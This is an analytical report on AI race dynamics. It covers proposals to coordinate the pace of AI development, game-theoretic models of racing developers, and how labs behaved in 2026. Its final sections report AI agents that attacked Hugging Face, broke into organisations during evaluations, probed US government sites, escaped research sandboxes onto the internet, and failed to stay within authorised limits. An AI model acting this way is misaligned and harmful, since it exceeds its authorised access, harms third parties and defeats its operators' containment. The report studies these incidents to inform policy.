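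Supporters answer that the government should make the rule. If Congress orders every developer to slow down, they are obeying a law rather than a private agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he says that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method because it also covers those that won't cooperate.

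Hassabis's choice of model may help here. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions that members of the New York Stock Exchange charged, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. An AI standards body under similar supervision might get similar protection. The case is also a warning, because investors had paid fixed commissions for decades under a system that brokers ran for themselves.

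The accord avoids most of this difficulty because it requires so little. Each company hires its own auditor, and none agrees to delay a product. Regular meetings about safety standards are probably easier to defend than a joint limit on the pace of development, but they do much less to reduce race pressure.

### Rules that favour the leaders

The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel, arguing that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would stifle a newcomer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens the plan to letting drug companies design an approval process so costly that generic drug makers can't enter the market. The Examiner sees restrictions on open models as part of the same strategy.

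Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation to change companies' incentives. But while the American Conservative fears heavy rules, Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting AI companies write and enforce their own. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

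The choice of evaluators matters to both complaints. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, a small cost for a company that spends billions on a new model. If a law required evaluation on that scale, a challenger with one-tenth of Anthropic's budget would find it much harder to pay.

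Supporters can reply that a rule for frontier developers does not apply to smaller companies until they approach the frontier. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though Willison notes that it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, one way followers catch up. Anthropic also accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them, which is at least inconsistent with wanting rules only for others.

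These replies address the burden of paperwork better than the effect of limits on the pace of progress. Such a limit tends to preserve the ranking of developers when it takes effect, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A challenger that expected to overtake Anthropic would lose that chance. This is a good reason not to let the leader draft the rule, though a limit may still be worth having if it makes the race safer, even with a less deserving winner. Public funding for evaluators would remove part of the problem, because newcomers wouldn't have to pay for evaluations and evaluators wouldn't need to please clients.

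### Developers abroad

An American law can't slow a Chinese developer. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* expresses doubt that foreign companies would submit to an American standards body. The only incentive Hassabis gives them is that frontier models would have to pass the body's assessment. China had already called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

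If only American developers slow down, they can gain no more time than their lead, which was about four months in July. If the Americans halved their speed while the Chinese carried on as before, the gap would shrink by half a month each month and close after about eight months. By then the Americans would have delayed their own progress by four months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same four months in total before China drew level, whereas Amodei wants a year or two.

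The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese developers partly follow American work and might slow down too if there were less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep strict export controls on chips, which could widen the lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. The American hardware advantage supports his view, but the gap between American and Chinese models suggests the lead is much less secure than he believes.

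The first replies from the two governments were hostile. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance. That suspicion is understandable, because the proposal pairs export controls with an invitation to cooperate.

Even so, Trump and Xi agreed later in September to start talks on AI. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would begin by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

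US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI in November, before the two countries' presidents met again in Shenzhen. The governments planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep humans in control of AI, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. None of this would slow either country's developers, but an incident channel could still be valuable, because a government that gets a prompt explanation for a runaway AI agent is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

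After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. By early December, the publicly known results were a plan to compare testing methods, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. A common speed limit would require each country to let the other check something it now keeps secret, and neither had publicly offered that. Supporters can fairly say that rivals often start with small measures and build up trust.

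### When the prize is close

A company gives up little by keeping a voluntary promise while its products are similar to its rivals'. It gives up far more if the next training run might produce a system that can do most of its own research. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A chief executive who believes this has a strong reason to break the promise when it matters most.

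Suppose that breaking a speed limit would earn a developer $10 billion and that it has a 50% chance of being caught. If the developer considers only money, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the approach of much more capable AI raises the gain to $100 billion, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion. Embedded evaluators who raise the chance of detection to 90% reduce the required penalty to about $111 billion. Without a penalty, however, even certain detection deters a company only if it fears losing customers, staff or its reputation.

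Supporters mostly accept this point, so they regard voluntary measures as temporary. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Companies can admit evaluators now and work out with them what to measure, so that Congress has a tested system to write into law. The risk is that the voluntary system works just well enough in quiet times for Congress to decide that no law is necessary.

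Fines on the scale of $200 billion are hard to imagine, and a company racing for an enormous prize might pay them anyway. An order to stop a training run or withdraw a model would work better, because it takes away the gain, however large. The US government has already caused one such suspension, that of Fable 5 in June. But Trump has since vowed to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so the strongest penalty for breaking a common rule would depend on an administration that doesn't yet want the rule.

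## Whether more developers means a faster and riskier race: the theory

The size of the penalty a common rule needs depends on how strongly developers would race without the rule, and on whether an extra developer makes the others race harder. Economists have studied both questions with game theory. They write down what a developer gains from speed and what it risks, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. This method can show which assumptions make an extra developer dangerous, and those assumptions are easier to debate than the conclusion, though it can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do next year.

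### Teams that trade safety for speed

Most later work builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, everyone faces a 30% chance of disaster.

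A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one team considers lowering its level by a small amount d. This would raise its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning is worth e × s more to the team than losing, so its expected payoff would rise by d × e × s/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it would now be more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by d/n. At the equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal, so s = μ/(n × e). If this value is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

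With μ = 2 and full enmity, the teams in a two-team race choose full safety, but they accept a 33% risk of disaster when there are three teams, 50% when there are four and 60% when there are five. Halving the enmity removes the risk in races of up to four teams and lowers it to 20% with five. With μ = 1 and full enmity, skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, and even two teams accept a 50% risk.

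Surprisingly, with two hostile teams and μ = 2, the risk rises as the teams know more about their capabilities. There is no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. It is 42% if both capabilities are public, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, and two teams that are nearly level both give up most of their precautions.

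Even here, adding a third team can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low. The best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win.

Lower enmity helps in every version, and one way to lower it may be for developers to promise to share very large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise using the same framework. A developer that would get part of a rival's winnings has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival.

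### Racing at a loss

Armstrong and his co-authors took each team's capability as given, but a real developer has to divide a limited supply of chips and engineers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let each firm split its resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

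They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. The industry then goes faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. The assumption of a fixed pool matters to this result, and it fits a merger or a break-up, where the same chips change hands, better than it fits a newcomer that builds its own data centres.

A firm can expect to benefit from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

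An example with invented numbers makes this less paradoxical. Three equal firms compete for a prize of 100, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each would lose 300. A firm that races can expect 0.5 × 33 − 0.5 × 300, or about −133. A firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe but has no chance of the prize, so it can expect −150, which is worse. But if its departure made the others safer and the risk fell below about 44%, it would do better to leave. Firms are therefore trapped in the race only if they believe their own restraint would make little difference.

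*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region". It treats AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later, and finds conditions under which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Its conclusion about the law is more hopeful. Well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction, because the same alignment failure could also cause smaller harms that leave people alive to sue.

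The critical number also affects whether limiting developers' chips is wise. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, since each can devote more to safety, and more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The finding supports having few developers, but gives much less support to relying on chip taxes alone.

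Adding the right kind of developer can also make the race safer. A public project that put safety first could lead its private competitors to be more careful. Unlike the centralised projects discussed earlier, it would compete with other developers rather than replace them.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that danger requires at least two, but that each additional one makes the players less reckless. All of them end up taking the same amount of risk, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines how much risk can persist. If that is right, regulators should worry more about who the most reckless developer is than about whether there are three or six. The two models agree that going from one developer to two creates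 the problem, but disagree about the effect of adding more.

### How long a racing developer will wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race numerically over a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%, so a developer's only real choice is how fast to go.

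Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might happen. Part of the hazard comes from having a capable system, and part from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Safety researchers learn something every month, which makes each later stage less dangerous. But a slower takeoff also means more months of exposure, so delay is worthwhile only if the learning lowers H by more than the extra exposure raises it.

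Gan calls the resulting fall in H the value of a month. If it is 8.3%, then H falls by 0.083 when every developer takes a month longer, which would reduce a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%. A racing developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the discount rate, the value a developer loses by getting its payoff a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
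- κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by exp(κ). With Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of a year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the developers could earn. If the prize is worth Π and each developer is worth B without it, then π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets Π at three times B, which makes π equal to 3/(3 + N).

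The formula follows from the choice facing one of three developers. Arriving a month sooner gains it 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from getting the prize earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning it. If it alone waits a month, the shared hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three waited. A month's delay by all three therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a single developer benefits from waiting.

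| Developers | Nr | π | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50% | 0.60 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00% | 0.43 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | | | | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

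Each extra rival reduces π, because the prize stays the same while the industry grows. But each is also another developer to take the prize from, and that effect is stronger. A fifth developer changes nothing, because four already spend everything on capability research except the 5% for safety.

Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer, the hurdle falls to r. All the developers finish at the same time and one of them still gets the prize, so the only drawback of delay is the wait. The formula also gives r when N is 1, so a single developer would behave exactly like three under a common rule. By this measure, going from one developer to two adds 47 percentage points of risk, a third developer adds 22, and a fourth adds 6. A regulator who merged three developers into two would therefore cut the risk by 22 percentage points, but merging five into four would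 not reduce it.

### How much the numbers depend on their inputs

These percentages are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgment. Gan then chose κ so that three developers would put half their computing power into research. The three-developer figures are therefore inputs, and only the other rows are results. Halving κ reduces the three-developer risk to 49%, and doubling κ gives 81%.

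The 6% also depends on a very demanding rule, under which developers would use less than a thousandth of their computing power for capability research and the takeoff would last almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best result would be 47%. That is still well below 75%, but a politician who heard only the 6% would greatly overestimate what a one-year slowdown can achieve.

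Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%. A developer then accepts a month's delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three developers choose the assumed speed. The surveys of AI researchers that he cites give median risks of 5% to 10%, below that threshold, but they didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which most people would presumably give a higher figure.

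How much each cause contributes to the race also depends on the starting risk. Developers go too fast partly because speed wins the prize, and partly because each one's restraint removes only some of the shared danger. At a starting risk of 75%, making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if that change comes first, but only 39% if developers already have to account for the whole hazard their research adds. The two figures average 65%, and the average falls to 44% when the starting risk is 25%. Profit sharing addresses the prize and liability addresses the uncounted danger, so these results give some support to both. A generous windfall clause might roughly halve π from 0.50 to 0.25, which would reduce the racing risk from 75% to 49%.

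The results in the table also depend on the assumption that four developers at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is hard to believe of real developers, since each additional company training powerful systems could also lose control of one.

Gan therefore also holds the hazard per developer fixed, so that each one adds to the total danger. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, which is about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth or fifth developer now makes each of the others slightly more patient, which can slow the race, because the prize is a smaller part of what everyone has to lose. The total risk still rises with each added developer in every case Gan calculated, from one to five, because there are more sources of danger.

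### Publication, audits and restraint

Gan's oddest result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow down to the pace of a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, because rivals would share in every discovery. A developer that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward and add danger, but gain no advantage.

Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this. A delay gives the publisher a head start, private research brings the race back, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. His result also applies to research findings, not finished systems, so a company that releases an open-weight model months after training it and keeps its methods private has given rivals much less than the result requires. Supporters of withholding would add that criminals can also read published findings, a risk the model leaves out.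 Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that secrecy is the cautious choice.

Audits reduce the risk less than a common rule would. The White House accord leaves speed to each developer, so in Gan's model each one gains as much from racing as before. Suppose audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The racing risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The same safety effort under a common rule would bring the risk down to 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Gan doesn't model how well the accord's oversight works, so his calculations leave out the possibility that a good auditor finds a dangerous flaw.

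He is almost as pessimistic about one company's restraint. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The overall risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect more from restraint, because in their model rivals should also slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution.

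Gan's algebra explains part of this difference. When one developer shows slightly more restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds N(N − 2)B. With a prize of 3B, a single rival slows down, two rivals don't react, and three or more would speed up if they weren't already at their limit. So the idea that a careful company can lead by example is most plausible when it has very few rivals.

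### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that developers are safest when they know nothing about one another. This would mean that embedded evaluators and published test results increase risk if they give developers information about their rivals, but later work suggests the result holds only for certain kinds of race.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, reconsiders the question with a model in which public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals may relax if they learn they are far apart, since the leader is secure and the follower has little chance of winning, but they may cut corners if they learn they are close. Disclosure usually reduces the danger, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.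 Armstrong and his co-authors studied the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins, so the two results are compatible.

Closeness also matters in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), who find that developers with similar technologies are more likely to release a system prematurely. Today's leading developers seem fairly similar, judging by how often they overtake one another. If the next advance also brought a decisive advantage, publishing developers' exact capabilities could make the race riskier.

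In all these models of disclosure, developers learn something and then choose their level of safety once. In two papers by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers can instead watch each other and react, so a developer that sees its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each improve their technology until they stop for good. In the model, only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm that reaches that point can stop without fear because it knows its rival will notice and stop too. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, so adding a developer need not remove this limit if every firm can see immediately when the others stop.

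It breaks down when news travels slowly, because a firm that stops then falls behind its rival while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing, in which case a disaster is certain. The more dangerous the technology, the longer the delay they can tolerate, because racing on becomes less attractive.

The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that the other will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either race or both stop at once. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

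Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when the delay falls in a middle range. A firm then loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If their unit of time is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. They can't when it takes 7 to 28 months, and below 7 months restraint becomes possible again. The exact figures mean little, but the example shows that a half-built monitoring system could be worse than none.

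Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to what Amodei means by pacing, since firms can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed of development is 1. Danger appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it grows as the gap widens. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

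The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. This is the extra profit growth when both race instead of keeping level with safety, so they prefer a race even if they could agree not to have one.
- If the hazard is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms would prefer pacing. A firm that expects its rival to race will still race.
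- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. The danger then exceeds everything a firm gains from racing, so the leader does better to pause for a while even against a rival that never does.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a firm that moves only as fast as safety research then gives up less speed.

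In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger leads to more restraint, while in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can race towards an outcome they expect to be terrible. The results differ largely because of what one firm can achieve alone. Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by the most advanced firm, so a leader immediately limits its own risk by pausing. In the trap that Dziuda describes, a firm that drops out still faces the danger from the firms that continue. A company well ahead of its rivals is closer to the first situation, while one of five evenly matched companies is closer to the second.

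Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's system becomes visible only when released, after a lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm and the lag is six months, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before release. This would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at any lag.

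The disagreement about information is therefore partly about what developers learn. Telling rivals exactly how capable each of them is can make them race harder if they are nearly level, while promptly confirming that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace makes cheating less attractive. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is within a limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. Even this may not work near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage unstable.

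### What the models leave out

Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh in both papers, assume that developers are identical and hold the same view of the danger. Real companies have different leads, budgets and beliefs. An executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% will race in conditions where one who puts it at 25% would wait, and adding developers makes it more likely that at least one of them thinks the risk is low. Polborn's result about the most reckless player comes closest to capturing this, though the players in it differ in recklessness rather than beliefs.

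The models also leave out most of the ways Davidson and Hadshar think competition can improve safety. If those effects are real, the models overstate the danger that an extra developer adds, though nobody has shown by how much.

The number of developers stays fixed throughout each modelled race. In reality, a slowdown by three leaders would give followers time to catch up, and a rule for three companies might have to cover seven before the takeoff was over. Gan's 69-month rule would be especially vulnerable to this problem, and it would also keep useful technology from the public for years. He counts neither that delay nor the losses that a catastrophe would cause to anyone other than the developers. His common rule is therefore best for the companies but may be too fast or too slow for everybody else.

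Most of this work assumes that any catastrophe is total and final. This leaves out smaller accidents that might frighten developers or governments into caution, as well as theft, misuse by customers and the shared outages that worry supporters of dispersal. A model in which having only one developer is safest does not cover what that developer might do with its power.

The theory also mostly leaves out states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government may want an advantage over its rival even if that reduces its own companies' profits. It can also sabotage a competitor's data centres or speed up its own project in response to a rival's, such as a merged American project.

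Finally, nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. Gan's κ depends on how much a month's lead is worth to a developer in customers, staff and investment. The companies may know that value better than any economist, but they have a reason to exaggerate it when they explain why they can't slow down alone.

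## How the leading developers and states have behaved under competition

Only the companies know how much they value a month's lead, but outsiders can see whether they keep promises that could put them at a competitive disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the best-known promise of this kind, citing other developers' conduct. Even so, by the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each held back training or a product on safety grounds.

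### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

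Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The two differ most for AI that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a system should make a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state, could use it or a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical development work, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

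Anthropic described pausing AI development as a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is plausible, though Gan's model only partly supports it. In the model, when one of three developers slows down alone, the risk still falls, by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. But the cautious developer in the model keeps its computing power. Anthropic fears that a real company that slowed down would fall behind. Such a company would then presumably lose some of the customers and investors who pay for its safety work.

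A conditional version of the pause survives in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near the same level can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

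The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The appendix also doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation in which race pressure is greatest. The lead has been changing every couple of months, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and the promise to match the others no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. It kept the appendix in version 3.4, dated 8 July.

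The original promise was weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Its closest rivals had escape clauses too. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. All three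 companies that have led Epoch AI's index had therefore reserved the right to do less on safety if their competitors did.

OpenAI's clause is triggered by something a rival has already done and outsiders can verify. Anthropic rewrote its policy in anticipation of a problem that it said had not arisen. The rewrite is fairly strong evidence of race pressure, because the prospect of careless rivals alone changed what one of the most safety-minded developers was willing to promise.

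### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

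OpenAI continued smaller training runs, research and product work during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, more than five weeks after disclosing the attack. It was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

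OpenAI's rivals did not join its pause. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that neither was stopping. Anthropic did slow some of its work, disclosing on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its own models had broken into three organisations during such evaluations, which gave it a reason to slow down regardless of OpenAI's pause.

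OpenAI also announced the two-week pause only after it had ended. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm is willing to stop because its rival will see this and stop too. A pause that a company reveals afterwards can't prompt rivals to stop, although the secrecy does keep them from exploiting the delay.

The September pause was shorter but wider. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The public heard about this on Friday 25 September, hours after the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information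 from the SEC. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, five days before the announcement, although the timing of the announcement made the government sites look like the cause.

While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and some got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access and restarted training. It told the public on 23 October, three weeks later. By then, outside reviewers had found further weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production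 safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Competitors kept releasing products during OpenAI's absence. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The timing shows that neither company waited for OpenAI, but not that either sped up to exploit its absence, because both must have planned these launches earlier.

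Two other developers delayed or shelved models for safety reasons that autumn. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two weeks earlier, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, because a company could wait when it had to.

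### Weak race pressure or strong publicity

Zuckerberg's inference would be reasonable if waiting had badly hurt OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. In Gan's model, losing 25 days would reduce a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the main prize by about 6%. OpenAI's actual loss was probably smaller, because much of its work continued. Even a company under heavy race pressure might accept a loss of that size to stop its own agents from attacking strangers.

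Most of the pauses also came after incidents that had become public or soon would. A developer in that position risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of worried employees if it carries on as before. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. Freedman thought that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

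Two cases are harder to attribute to publicity. OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August because of its own test results. Its framework, first published in 2023, required it to have the right safeguards in place before proceeding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had informed the government voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure also occurred in an internal test rather than in the outside world. Written thresholds and internal tests therefore seem to have some effect independent of publicity, though lawmakers and journalists were already watching OpenAI closely that summer.

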